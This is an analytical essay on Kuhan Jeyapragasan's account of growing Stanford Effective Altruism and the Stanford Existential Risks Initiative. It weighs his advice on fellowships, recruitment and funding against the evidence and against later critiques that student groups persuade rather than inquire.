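# Kuhan Jeyapragasan's lessons from running Stanford Effective Altruism and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

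## What happened at Stanford between 2019 and 2022

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good and then do it, often through their choice of career. Some work on global poverty or the treatment of farm animals. Others work on reducing existential risk, the risk that something such as advanced AI or an engineered pandemic will cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Many of them do so because of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

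Student groups bring these ideas to universities. A typical group holds talks and discussions and runs an unpaid introductory fellowship, which is a course of weekly readings and small-group discussions for newcomers. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the groups with grants, training and advice. People in the movement call all this work community building.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford Effective Altruism (Stanford EA) from 2019. In August 2021 he published an account of how it had grown from one active organizer to what he called one of the largest EA groups in the world, and he urged organizers elsewhere to try the same. His advice relies heavily on Stanford EA's experience, so it matters what happened there, in what order, and who paid for it.

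### One organizer and a weekly discussion

For a few years before 2019, the group had "effectively one real organizer", Jake McKinnon. It held weekly discussions that few people attended and occasional talks. Jeyapragasan estimates that these brought in no new committed members for years.

Jeyapragasan was one of the students Stanford EA failed to keep. He came to Stanford in 2015 planning to be a doctor, began to doubt the plan after his first year, and searched Google for something like "most impactful careers". That led him to 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that he went to a few Stanford EA meetings soon afterwards and then stayed away for about three years. He found the discussions stimulating, but they moved fast and he felt intimidated by how much he did not know. The meetings were on Sunday afternoons,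 when he often had homework due the next day. They also gave him little help with his original question of what to do with his career. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, had visited the group a handful of times and remembered very intelligent people at the cutting edge of the movement's ideas. Both memories are probably accurate, since a discussion that suited someone like Wiblin would have been hard for a newcomer to follow.

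Jeyapragasan gives slightly different accounts of what changed in 2019. In the 2021 post, he credits McKinnon, who had begun to worry about succession and spent a lot of time talking to a few curious newcomers. McKinnon, commenting under the post, recalled dinners several times a week and said his biggest regret of college was waiting until his last year to do this. In the interview, Jeyapragasan describes the turning point as a CEA retreat for North American group organizers, which he attended only because another Stanford member could not. There he learned that CEA paid people to organize groups. He applied, was approved in about April 2019, and from September held a grant for 20 hours a week instead of the teaching assistantship he had planned for his master's degree.

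### The first year

He estimates that he worked 40 hours a week alongside his degree, about twice what the grant covered. That includes reading, brainstorming and socializing as well as organizing, and he thought 10 to 20 hours would have been enough for the essentials. Stanford EA in this period is a poor example of what volunteers can do in their spare time, because it had something close to a full-time organizer on half-time pay.

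Jeyapragasan spent the summer of 2019 reading about effective altruism and questioning people who had run groups at Stanford, Oxford and Cambridge. He borrowed heavily from other groups. The first introductory fellowship followed Harvard's syllabus, the first career workshop used a worksheet nearly identical to one from London, and he learned how to run a retreat from Yale's handover notes. When term began, he and the other organizers used individual messages, emails and Facebook posts to reach anyone who might be interested. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, happened to be speaking on the day of the fair for service-oriented student societies, so they took flyers and cardboard signs to the fair. The fellowship began as one large discussion section, which Jeyapragasan soon split into small groups.

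The 2021 post opens with amazement that "a year of work" could turn a one-organizer group into one of the largest anywhere. A fellow organizer commented that she was astounded at the speed and sorry that her own group had not developed the same way. "To set realistic expectations", Jeyapragasan replied that much of the growth had come in the second year, 2020 to 2021, as had the achievements listed at the top of the post. The first year had mostly produced five to ten highly dedicated core organizers and the beginnings of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). He added that he had had several advantages, including the grant, being in the Bay Area, and luck in his co-organizers.

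According to the corrected version, a year of nearly full-time work produces a small team, which then grows the group. The opening alone would lead an organizer to expect a big group after twelve months. The post gives no membership count or comparison with other groups to support the phrase "one of the largest". Its attendance figures for particular programmes are more useful, though many of the people counted were far from Stanford.

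### A course on human extinction becomes an initiative

SERI grew out of a course that two professors had started on their own. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist in the School of Medicine, wrote to Paul Edwards to ask if he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards had just accepted a job at Stanford and was still living in Michigan. He had worked on climate change for 30 years and before that on the role of computers in nuclear war. He had never met Luby, but he told the student newspaper that he "immediately said, 'Yes.'" According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), they first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in the spring of 2019, and about 100 students took it in its second year. The course covered climate change, nuclear war, uncontrollable AI, and natural and artificial plagues. First-year students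 could take it to meet a university requirement, which probably helped enrolment.

Luby remembered that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", then got in touch, and that Open Philanthropy did too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder of AI safety work and university groups. The newspaper later amended its article to make clear that Jeyapragasan had not connected the professors with that money. The first grant, which Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University* page dates to December 2019, gave $250,000 for Luby and Edwards to expand their activities, including student research and a speaker series. That was five months before SERI had a name, so the students joined a venture that already had two senior academics, a popular course and funding. This makes SERI a weak example of what a student group can start from nothing. Jeyapragasan writes in his post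 that SERI would have been impossible without its faculty directors and Open Philanthropy.

SERI launched on 15 May 2020 at the Center for International Security and Cooperation, a long-established policy centre within Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies. Professors Luby and Edwards, who both belonged to the centre, led SERI, and students did most of the organizing. After Jeyapragasan finished his master's degree, the university employed him as programme director, and in mid-2022 he was still SERI's only full-time employee.

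SERI's main offering was a research fellowship, in which students spent a summer on a mentored project, usually for pay. For the first round, in 2020, SERI planned to fund 10 to 20 undergraduate projects with stipends of $7,500 each. Applicants had to find a mentor and write a proposal, and scores did. Climate change was the most common subject, The Stanford Daily reported. The 2021 round had about 70 places. According to Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, SERI ran it with researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and past projects included a study of the nuclear hotline and forecasts of how fast AI capabilities might take off. Jeyapragasan wrote that SERI was running a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and longtermism that year, partly because the Oxford institute could not run its own that summer.

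In April 2021 SERI held an online conference on existential risk. Speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the former NATO official Rose Gottemoeller, and more than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended. Jeyapragasan and students ran it almost by themselves, and they held a second one the following year.

Most of the money for all this came from Open Philanthropy. In January 2021 it recommended $1.5 million over two years for fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support. Separate grants put $210,000 towards summer stipends and covered up to $24,000 of copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, for people at the conference. Open Philanthropy later added $630,000 for general support, which, with the original $250,000, brought its total to about $2.6 million. Other funders gave far less. By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing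 Fund had contributed $125,000 and Effective Altruism Funds $60,000, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* page.

Founders Pledge, which recommends charities to donors, endorsed SERI in 2021. The endorsement was hardly independent, since it relied on Open Philanthropy's research, and Founders Pledge disclosed that Open Philanthropy had given it unrelated grants. Founders Pledge also acknowledged that SERI's results were hard to judge, because a student who became interested in existential risk through SERI might not be able to affect anything for many years, and SERI would then be one influence among several.

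### Going online

The pandemic closed the campus in the middle of Jeyapragasan's first year in charge, and many student groups lost momentum or stopped. Stanford EA moved its spring 2020 introductory fellowship online and, since nobody would be meeting in person anyway, opened it to the public. This took only another hour or two from each of several committed members, who led the extra discussions. Groups at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus University later ran fellowships jointly with Stanford. More than a dozen organizers from other countries took the course, and some planned to run their own. Jeyapragasan reported these figures in a late 2020 post, and said that the group by then had about twice as many active organizers as before the pandemic and about twice as much going on each week. He warned that its position was unusual, because he had a grant and the pandemic had affected his key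 organizers less than many others.

The same openness also helped smaller activities. More than half the people in a reading group on *The Precipice* came from outside Stanford, which kept the group large enough to continue as attendance fell over the weeks. An online social with Cambridge's group led to a biosecurity group across several universities. The introductory fellowship reached 300 participants in one term, which Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours was "pretty chaotic to organise".

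This led to a link with CEA's Virtual Programs, online courses in effective altruism that anyone in the world can join. Stanford's share of the credit is less clear. According to the 2021 post, the group ran all of the programmes in their first global rounds and introduced over 500 people to the main ideas. A year later Jeyapragasan said only that Stanford's open courses had been "at least somewhat instrumental" in the programmes' development, and mentioned that Oxford had done something similar with a more advanced course. The two statements are compatible, since the group could have run the first rounds without being the reason the programmes exist, but the later one is the safer guide to what Stanford caused.

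Stanford's academic year starts about three weeks after most American universities begin theirs. Several organizers also used that time to travel to other campuses and help groups there recruit in the opening weeks, when students choose their clubs.

### What came afterwards

The best-known offshoot of SERI is MATS, a research programme that began as ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. SERI trialled the programme in late 2021, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. Each participant finished by writing an explanation and extension of an existing piece of research, as described in the announcement *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*.

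Ryan Kidd, who now leads MATS, was one of the five people in that pilot. On the podcast *Into AI Safety* he described it as fairly informal, with a part-time online reading group for six weeks and then two months of research. All five had taken an AI safety course that Cambridge's EA group ran with help from SERI members. Kidd, a physicist from Australia who had led an EA group at his university, visited the organizers in Berkeley and gave them a list of suggestions, and they asked him to help run the next round. The call for applicants to that round, *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (Kidd, Warlop and Oliver Z, 2022), still carried SERI's name.

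The original organizers then left. Oliver Zhang went to help found the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, and Victor Warlop stayed for one more round. Christian Smith joined Kidd, and the two have run MATS since. The MATS staff page lists Kidd and Smith as co-founders, which is fair for the organization as it now exists but leaves out the people who started the pilot.

Open Philanthropy soon gave $195,000 for the first round and just over $1 million, in a further set of grants, for the second. MATS is now an independent charity with offices in Berkeley and London, and 631 researchers have taken part since late 2021, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. It is fair to credit SERI with starting MATS, but Stanford EA's share of the credit is harder to determine. Warlop and Zhang had worked on SERI's earlier programmes, so the student-run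 summers supplied the first organizers, but most of the growth happened after others had taken over MATS.

SERI still exists, apparently as a smaller and more academic organisation. It has continued to hold conferences and symposia, including one in 2026 on emerging technologies, but the student fellowship projects featured on the site that hosts its *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference* date only from 2020 and 2021. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* describes SERI's purpose as hosting and promoting academic scholarship, and does not mention the large student programmes of 2021. Jeyapragasan left for Boston, where he worked with student groups devoted to AI safety.

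## What the 2021 post advises and what supports it

Jeyapragasan wrote in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) that a student group should do as much good as it can, counting only the good that would not have happened otherwise. Because organizers can't observe this directly, he suggested counting highly engaged members instead, meaning people who plan their careers around doing the most good and take an active part in the EA community. To get more of them, he advised organizers to run programmes that keep people thinking about the ideas for many hours, and to make sure that everyone who might be interested hears about the group.

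He preferred a few such members to a large, sympathetic audience. He argued that someone who likes the ideas but keeps their old plans will probably do much less good, and that committed members also help the group grow. Following Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, he believed that many of the causes EA favours were short of dedicated people rather than money.

### The multiplier

Jeyapragasan's main argument for this work is what he calls the multiplier effect. A career lasts about 80,000 hours, and persuading someone else to switch to a career that does far more good may take a small fraction of that time. An organizer who persuades several people could therefore achieve more than they would by spending a whole career on direct work. He thought universities were the best place to try because so many able and altruistic people there have free time, few commitments and no settled plans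 for their future.

The post has enough figures for a rough illustration of the multiplier's size, which he did not calculate. Forty hours a week for 50 weeks is 2,000 hours. He credits the group with taking about 10 people from little knowledge of EA to great dedication, or 200 hours per person. He also guessed that perhaps half of the group's most committed members would not have become so committed without it. If that applies to these ten, the group made the difference for five of them, at 400 hours each, or one two-hundredth of a career.

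The total time was higher, because the 2,000 hours are his alone. Suppose eight other organizers each gave five hours a week for 30 weeks, adding 1,200 hours. Suppose also that it took two such years to produce the ten people, since the first year went mostly into building the team. That makes 6,400 hours for five people, or 1,280 each. If half of them later drop out, each lasting career change took 2,560 hours. These additional numbers are invented, but even with them, an organizer could redirect about 30 careers in the time one career takes.

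So the argument can hold even if the hours are far off, but it depends much more on what the new careers achieve. A redirected career adds only the difference between what someone does now and what they would have done, and a student who gives up useful work for a job they do badly may add nothing. Jeyapragasan came close to this point in his 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, when he said that he and other organizers had neglected how heavy-tailed impact might be, meaning that a few people may do most of the good. If that is right, one exceptional recruit could matter more than the other nine together, and a count of members would not show it.

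The illustration also leaves out costs, which at Stanford included Jeyapragasan's grant and the food at meetings. Taking the work to other campuses cost more. Open Philanthropy gave him $250,000 to travel to several American universities, cover their groups' expenses and pay organizers for their time.

### An attitude of responsibility

Much of the post is about attitude. Jeyapragasan wanted organizers to assume that if they did not do something, nobody would. This is often true in a small student group, where the fellowship will not happen unless someone runs it, and an interested student who is about to graduate may drift away unless someone arranges a conversation. He also warned organizers to consult others before doing anything public, since bad first impressions are hard to undo.

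In the interview he called this attitude "heroic responsibility", meaning that if you care about an outcome, having made a reasonable effort is no excuse for failing to achieve it. Wiblin thought it sounded a little stressful. Jeyapragasan agreed that it was intense and said he did not live up to it all the time.

He also wanted members to work out for themselves which problems matter most, argue about their disagreements, and act on their conclusions. He thought all of Stanford EA's core members chose their career plans mainly on EA grounds. Most were vegan, and some of the organizers co-founded a project on alternative proteins, which ran a class of nearly 100 people. This is good evidence that the core members were serious, but weaker evidence that the group made them so, because people already inclined to live this way were the most likely to join the core.

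### What drew students in

Students responded much better to messages about careers than about donations. Mentioning career planning and mentorship in advertisements for Stanford EA's introductory fellowship seemed to bring in the most people. Jeyapragasan gave three reasons. Many students have, or feel they have, little money. Talk of donating raises awkward questions about how the rich got their money, who should decide where it goes, and whether charity is a substitute for reform. Most students are also already trying to decide what to do with their lives, with little help from their universities.

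His reasons are plausible, and the last one fits his own history, since he found EA by searching for careers. Todd commented that he and his colleagues had set up 80,000 Hours partly because a career pitch was appealing. Still, Jeyapragasan was giving his impression as an organizer of what worked, and he did not report how many people signed up under different advertisements.

The group's standard introduction was a talk, which he published as *Intro to Effective Altruism Presentation Script (~35 Min Version)* for other groups to adapt. It draws heavily on a 2016 talk by Ajeya Cotra. The speaker begins with a personal story and then asks what $500 can buy. It can pay for lung cancer scans for about two people, adding roughly ten days to each life on average, or for 50 bednets that protect about 100 children from malaria for three years. The audience then guesses which of five schemes did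 most for school attendance in rural Kenya. Treating children for intestinal worms was about 20 times as cost-effective as giving them free uniforms, and telling parents about the benefits of education was even more cost-effective. Because most people cannot guess this, the speaker introduces a method for comparing problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily people can solve them. The talk then covers animals, future generations and longtermism.

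The speaker turns to what listeners might do only near the end of the talk. The speaker covers careers first, then donations, then talking to other people about EA, and gives the multiplier argument for the last. Newcomers therefore hear the case for recruiting others in their first talk, although the speaker recommends doing this through small conversations rather than mass publicity.

The first two rounds of the talk drew about 50 students on average, according to Jeyapragasan's *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*, and many signed up for the fellowships he advertised there. By August 2021 he was giving the talk every academic quarter, and he considered it one of the most valuable things he had done in the previous year.

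This seems to conflict with another of his lessons, that recurring programmes keep people much better than one-off events. Todd raised the point in the comments under the 2021 post. He wrote that one-off talks had found 80,000 Hours a lot of great people in its early days, but that they needed personal follow-up or a fellowship to lead into. He described an event as a chain of stages in which a failure in marketing, operations or follow-up loses most of the value. Jeyapragasan agreed about talks, and said he offered a one-to-one conversation to anyone interested. But he thought an organizer could skip following up with most people as long as they did it well with the few most likely to become very involved. Todd accepted that, provided organizers didn't skip any stage completely.

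### What kept them

Stanford EA's old weekly discussions had brought in no committed members for years, whereas the fellowship brought in a couple every quarter. Jeyapragasan presents this as the advantage of recurring programmes, but weekly discussions recur too. Something else must explain the difference, probably that fellows sign up for a fixed course, do the reading and are expected each week. The group's drop-in discussions still had poor turnout during the pandemic, when the group was thriving.

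Finishing a fellowship also doesn't guarantee that people will stay. About 30 students at the University of Chicago completed one over a year, but only zero to five people besides the leaders came to weekly meetings, according to *University Groups Should Run Socials*. In a later quarter, attendance averaged 13 overall and 17 in the three weeks with food, which implies about nine in the three weeks without. Six meetings is a small sample, but the organizers thought that groups were already running the introductory course decently and handling what came after it much worse.

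Jeyapragasan tried to solve the same problem mostly by helping members become friends. Stanford EA set a time and dining hall for lunch every day so that any member without other plans had company. It paired new members with experienced ones, and its administrative group chat gradually turned into a chat among friends. He wanted organizers to invite newer people to meals too, so that the core members did not become a clique. He also thought one-to-one conversations were very important. Nearly all of the turning points in his own involvement came from such conversations or from books. A scheme that matched members for weekly conversations worked less well because many pairs never met.

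Jeyapragasan also recommended living together, which made Todd uneasy. Todd had done it himself and knew it could work, but had also seen that it could cause romantic trouble and lead people to lose their other friends and have no life apart from doing good. Jeyapragasan replied that students normally live with friends, and that the benefits of closer friendship and of seeing how dedicated people live tended to outweigh the drawbacks. Todd then narrowed his objection to people who live only with EA members while EA is also their main activity outside their studies. He might encourage a newcomer to live with other members for a few years, and someone already deeply involved to live with people outside the movement. This seems the better advice, because living with members helps newcomers make friends but mainly puts a committed organizer's outside friendships at risk.

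People who finish a course and like the group need a next step. At Stanford, a fellow could go on to an in-depth fellowship or join the organizing team, then take a career-planning course or join a reading group, and eventually serve on the board. Jeyapragasan told organizers to mention the next step several times, particularly just before a deadline. He wrote that several successful groups, including Stanford's, had nearly collapsed when their organizers left. He advised organizers to find one or two people who will reliably keep the group running for three years or more after the current organizers leave. He also passed on a rule from Yale's group that a sole president should not be someone who leaves the following year, because a president who stays on can advise the next one.

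### The fellowship redesign

The most useful evidence in the post concerns a change to the introductory fellowship. When the fellowship first ran, 15 to 20 fellows met weekly for one large discussion with catered food. Only one became more involved afterwards, and Jeyapragasan thought this was largely because that fellow was friends with an organizer.

He then split the fellows into groups of two to five per organizer, and had the most success with three. Attendance rose, and more fellows did the reading. Organizers could answer each person's questions and objections, and they became friends with the fellows. After that, 5 to 10 Stanford fellows regularly said they wanted to be more involved, and one to three became highly engaged organizers each quarter.

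The first version converted one fellow in 15 to 20, or about 5 to 7 percent. The same rate can't be calculated for the later version because the post does not say how many Stanford students took part each quarter. If there were 20, one to three new organizers would be 5 to 15 percent, a clear improvement at the upper end. If there were 60, it would be about 2 to 5 percent, and the small groups would have done no better than the large one. The total of 300 participants in one term can't be used to calculate the Stanford rate, since the course was by then open to people worldwide. The outcomes also differ, because becoming "more involved" is a lower bar than becoming a highly engaged organizer, and saying that you want to be more involved is a lower bar still.

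Any of several other changes in the same period could have raised the number who stayed. In 2020 the fellowship moved online, the group expanded, and the fellowship began to get applicants from the new introductory talk. Fellowship graduates had more to join, including reading groups and groups on particular causes, and first-year students had few other ways to meet people. The organizers were also gaining experience.

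One commenter on the post asked for attendance and retention figures, and worried that a single dropout from a discussion group of three would demoralize the others. Jeyapragasan did not reply to the comment. An organization with enough fellows could test the format by randomly assigning them to large or small discussions in the same term and comparing how many from each were still active a year later.

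Small groups are probably still the right choice. The mechanism makes sense and fits the first round's one success, which came through friendship with an organizer. But the evidence is one poor term followed by several better ones.

### The first weeks of term

In September 2021, a month after the post, Jeyapragasan argued that the two months around the start of the academic year matter more for recruiting students than all the other months combined. Students then have time to spare, are looking for friends and activities, and tend to stick with what they choose. His best example is Stanford's a cappella groups, one of which he had joined. They recruit before the older students are back on campus, hold auditions in the first week, and every year persuade nearly 100 students to sing for six or more hours a week.

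Jeyapragasan recommended setting up tables in busy places, emailing as many students as possible and setting early deadlines for fellowships. Two days of tables at MIT produced about 40 email sign-ups an hour, around five students interested in helping to run the group, and one application for an organizing grant. He also reported that most of Stanford EA's highly involved members had first joined in the autumn of their first or second year. That may partly reflect when the group recruited hardest, though he believed first-year students were also more receptive.

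The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) later gave much the same advice. Its *Framing Outreach* recommends an outreach push from the week before classes until two weeks into term, and calls this considerably more effective than later outreach. CEA also thinks that organizers at top universities should spend more time building their own or other members' skills than doing outreach.

Some later evidence suggests that early preparation helps. In a pilot, CEA gave some university groups mentoring from the summer, a planning retreat in August and other support. Applications to their introductory fellowships averaged 32 per group that autumn, up from 14 a year before. CEA lacked full baseline data and treated applications as only one measure among many. Because the groups also received several kinds of help, it is impossible to tell from the rise how much the timing contributed.

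### Opportunity cost

Jeyapragasan's other later theme was the good that organizers fail to do when they choose the wrong task. In *Beware Invisible Mistakes* (2022), he wrote that a poorly attended event is an obvious failure, but nobody notices when an organizer runs a successful event and could have done something ten times as useful. His remedy was to ask regularly what might be 10 or even 1,000 times more valuable than his current work, and to have friends who would tell him if he was working on the wrong thing. He told 80,000 Hours that this kind of brainstorming had led to SERI's existential risk conference.

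It also led him to criticize his own record. He said in the interview that he had early on tried to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact" by running large programmes and doing as much outreach as possible. He came to think that this had partly taken attention away from the most engaged members, who were likely to do most of the good. The 2021 post had already advised organizers to put deep engagement before shallow engagement, but by his own account he had not followed that principle well enough. Organizers who copy Stanford's programmes because they were big may repeat the mistake.

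### How far the results transfer

Jeyapragasan told organizers in the post, "You (yes, you!) can do similar things", and described his team as mostly unorganized students who cared a lot. He acknowledged the advantages of paid time, a Bay Area location and able co-organizers, but believed that others could repeat the growth without them.

Jeyapragasan's most important claim here is that 10 to 20 hours a week would cover the essentials, but this is an estimate he never tested. One organizer replied that he had about six hours a week for his group, that his talks often drew only the existing team, and that he had no clear idea how to run a fellowship. He wondered whether the group could grow on six hours a week or whether he should use that time to look for a successor with more time. Another organizer thought six hours could sustain reasonable growth, but had just started and admitted having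 little experience.

A fellowship with small discussions is hard to run without enough organizers. At Jeyapragasan's preferred ratio of three fellows to an organizer, a class of 18 needs six discussion groups. One commenter estimated that each group takes an organizer about an hour a week, or two and a half if the organizer still has to do the reading. Six organizers can easily share this work, but a lone volunteer would spend six hours a week on it, in addition to advertising and meeting people for lunch. Jeyapragasan recommended that small campus groups join a larger group's fellowship or run one together, which solves the staffing problem but gives new members fewer friends on their own campus.

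The University of Chicago account offers some support for his optimism. It suggests that introductory fellowships at similar universities reached similar sizes and lost similar shares of their members, while groups differed widely in how many people they kept afterwards. If so, an ordinary group can expect to copy Stanford's course fairly well. Keeping people depends more on having organizers with time to befriend them, and Stanford had unusually many such organizers.

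## The objection that groups persuade rather than inquire

In May 2022, nine months after Jeyapragasan published his lessons, Theo Hawking (2022) argued in *Bad omens in current community building* that student groups were driving away some of the people the movement most needed. Hawking had known about effective altruism for years before university, but was put off by a local group that seemed to be trying too hard to be friendly. Other people then told Hawking with great confidence that EA was a trick to get members to sign away their future income, and Hawking decided not to get involved. The following year Dave Banerjee, who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group, made a similar complaint. Neither was writing about Stanford in particular, but between them they object to many of the things Jeyapragasan told organizers to do.

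### Counting members

Hawking starts with the number that groups were trying to raise, their count of highly engaged members. The movement's leaders wanted more of these members, and probably pictured a larger community that would also think clearly and work well together. A student who has only been at university for a year or so hears the simpler message that the group is doing well if it has more of them by the end of the year. Such members are easier to recognize than a civil servant who has seriously considered the ideas and would take a call from someone in the movement, though that civil servant may be very useful. Hawking's general point is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

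Trying to raise the count then changes how organizers behave. Hawking had seen them read from scripts when introducing EA and record details of conversations in a contact database without asking. One admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new student into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. Hawking found this off-putting and was surprised that so many organizers didn't.

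To explain who stays, Hawking imagines two students at their first fellowship session. Alice has talked to communists, crypto enthusiasts and other people with strange ideas, and she is used to hearing arguments she can't immediately answer. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her but build on those assumptions anyway. Bob came to university feeling aimless and secretly wants someone to tell him what to do. The arguments amaze him, and he partly wants them to be true, because then he would have important work and a close group of friends. An organizer who needs more engaged members will talk to Bob rather than Alice.

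Hawking accepts that this may be the right choice on a given day. It becomes a problem when every group makes it, and when the Bobs go on to run groups of their own. Organizers are also unlikely to notice, because people who leave after an introductory talk rarely explain why, and someone who has heard from a friend that the group is a cult never comes.

Much of this applies to Stanford. Jeyapragasan's post told organizers to maximize the number of highly engaged members, and he published his introductory talk as a script. The complaint about scripts applies less to him than to the groups that borrowed his, since he was reading his own words. Stanford EA was also setting up a contact database that would remind organizers to call formerly active members every quarter. Hawking would probably dislike the database, but those calls are one of the few ways to find out why Alice left. The post also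 urged organizers to ask whether outsiders saw them as "preachy, out-of-touch, fanatical technocrats". A discussion group of three also leaves plenty of time for objections.

James, of the Global Challenges Project, which runs student workshops on existential risk, agreed with Hawking's advice to organizers but doubted the diagnosis. Most organizers he knew had several hours a week for their group and a lot of university work, and they talked to people who already agreed because it was easier. He thought CEA's definition of a highly engaged member was too vague to aim for, and that most groups were too chaotic to be good at "optimising for anything in particular". If he is right, groups need more resources so that organizers have time to talk to people like Alice.

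His explanation doesn't fit Stanford, where an organizer worked 40 hours a week and was trying to raise the number. James also said it would be very bad if funders were pressing groups for engaged members, though he had seen little sign of it. CEA's Community Building Grants, which paid Jeyapragasan, did create some such pressure. Their manager from 2018 to 2021 wrote in 2026 that CEA had judged the grants mainly by examples of members who went on to potentially impactful jobs. The manager now considers this a mistake, because it gave organizers a reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognize, but can't tell how much difference it made. Overwork may well explain what happens in most groups, though Hawking's account is more convincing for the few with money and staff.

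### How many people leave for this reason

Hawking's evidence is personal experience and the stories of four friends. One friend left an introductory talk feeling that she couldn't join only partway, so she didn't join. She now works in a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, so the world may have lost very little by her not joining. Another raised objections in a fellowship and got no satisfying answer. He later called something "too EA", meaning that it appeared to leave people a choice while pushing them in one direction.

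The closest thing to a measurement comes from a Cambridge organizer's comment on *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*. At a fair for new students, the organizer's stall was just past the EA one, and the people running it overheard about ten groups of three saying that EA was a cult. That is about 30 students, or 1 to 1.5 percent of the perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people who walked by. The true share could be much higher, since the people at the stall couldn't overhear everyone. But there is no way to know whether any of those 30 students would have joined a group that behaved differently.

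Another commenter didn't want the movement to give up useful tools over the opinions of "a few sarcastic teenagers", and pointed out that Alice and Bob are invented. One could just as easily invent a careful sceptic who likes the arguments and a drifter who leaves for another stall.

A mid-career data scientist who was new to the movement wrote in the same thread that its heavy focus on recruiting young students seemed "a bit predatory", and that the uniformity of members' reading and opinions felt a little like indoctrination. This person had stayed on the edge of the movement for about three years before signing up for an introductory course. Jeyapragasan also stayed away for about three years, but because the old Stanford group was rigorous and argumentative and he felt out of place there. Groups that concentrate on inquiry lose people too, and the old Stanford group recruited almost nobody.

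Hawking's mechanism probably operates to some extent in most groups that recruit hard, but nobody has measured how strong it is. Its importance depends on the work a group wants its members to do. Hawking concedes that one person working on AI safety is worth more than a hundred machine learning researchers who find it important but won't change jobs. That is close to Jeyapragasan's reason for preferring a few committed members. But Hawking also thinks that a few AI safety researchers do most of the good, and that they are unusually careful thinkers. If so, a group that gains five Bobs and loses one Alice could leave the field worse off even though it has more members.

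### Converging on AI safety at Columbia

Banerjee says he was closer to Bob. He loved Columbia's introductory fellowship. Three months after getting involved, he flew to San Francisco for a conference and then a retreat for longtermist organizers. People there talked confidently about ideas he knew nothing about, and he mostly nodded. Nearly everyone told him that AI safety was the most important problem, and he went home believing it. He says it took him several months to "sober up". In the meantime, people in the movement rewarded him socially for his new opinion and expected him to explain himself once he began to doubt it.

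He then did the same thing to others. At the end of a fellowship he was leading, he asked the five participants which problem was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health, and two chose AI safety, although neither of those two had a background in it. He urged them to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and he did not follow up with the other three. He now thinks he should have helped the two test their reasoning instead. Five students are far too few to generalize from, but he is an organizer describing a choice he made, which Hawking had only imagined.

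Nearly every highly engaged member Banerjee knew had settled on AI safety. The exceptions had mostly arrived committed to animal welfare or with a strong background in biology. He partly blamed the order of the fellowship's topics, which began with global poverty and animals before moving on to extinction, longtermism and AI. Students who liked only the early weeks could conclude that the group had no place for them.

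But he added that he probably overestimated facilitators' influence, and that people mostly become highly engaged because they already thought along similar lines. This weakens the charge of manipulation but doesn't answer Hawking, whose complaint is about who stays. It also makes the groups look less effective, because a student who already half agreed might have reached the same career without them.

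Agreement can spread because the evidence has changed, so Banerjee's observation that everyone converged doesn't by itself show that anyone applied pressure. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, cared mainly about ending animal farming when he joined Stanford EA, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. He changed his mind as AI systems improved, and in 2022 he helped start an AI safety group on campus, according to a Washington Post story that ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). Paul Edwards, one of SERI's two faculty directors, still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and later models convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

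The same story has details that support the critics. Edwards was uneasy that so much of the thinking took place on online forums, where comments replaced expert review. He called this an "alternate universe" that cut out academia. Mukobi, who wrote his plan for the new group with its reputation in mind, said it would avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors". This may have been tactful, but those professors were the people on campus best able to tell students what was wrong with the arguments.

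### Taking ideas seriously

In one section of his post, Jeyapragasan urges organizers to take ideas seriously and to give real thought to acting on what their beliefs imply. He was proud that Stanford's core members had changed their careers and diets because of what they believed, and that they engaged with ideas most people would find weird.

Banerjee thinks this is bad advice for newcomers. He cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that for almost everyone it is nearly always "the wrong strategy", or at least the last skill to learn. Until you can tell which ideas are correct, anyone who argues better than you do can talk you into acting on wrong ones.

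Banerjee and Jeyapragasan partly agree. Like Banerjee, Jeyapragasan wanted members to work out their own priorities and argue about them, and he was writing for organizers, who have usually had longer to think. But organizers pass their habits on, and Stanford's course for newcomers led towards career planning. Banerjee is right that a first-year student shouldn't reorganize a degree around an argument heard six weeks ago. Reading more or trying a summer project is a much smaller commitment and can show the student that the argument, or the career, was a mistake. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that he wished he had tried more small tests like these, since he spent three summers on research before learning that it didn't suit him.

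Banerjee thinks retreats make the problem worse. Students are in an unfamiliar place with people whose approval they want, and they stand out if they disagree. They have no time to look up counterarguments before the next conversation. He later ran a retreat for new members from four universities and felt he had failed because nobody left convinced.

Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied that retreats give people time to think about big questions, which ordinary life rarely does, and let them meet others who have acted on their answers. Her own first retreats were intense and she often felt she didn't belong, but she didn't regret them. She agreed that students need other communities to go back to. Ben Todd had made a similar point about living with other members.

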